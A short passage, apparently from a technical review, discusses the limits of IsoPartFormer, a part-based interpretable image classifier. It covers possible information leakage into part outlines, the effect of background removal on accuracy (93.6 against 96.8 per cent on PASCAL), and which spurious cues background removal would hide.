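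The explanation doesn't cover how each part is turned into a number, because a large transformer still does that. The program also uses features from the whole picture to locate the parts, so the outline of a part could carry information from outside it. Before locating the parts, the program removes the background around the object. This probably contributes to its lower accuracy on general objects. On PASCAL objects, IsoPartFormer reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 96.8 for the best competitor. Removing the background would also have hidden the water and the copyright tag from the classifier, but not a saddle on the horse.
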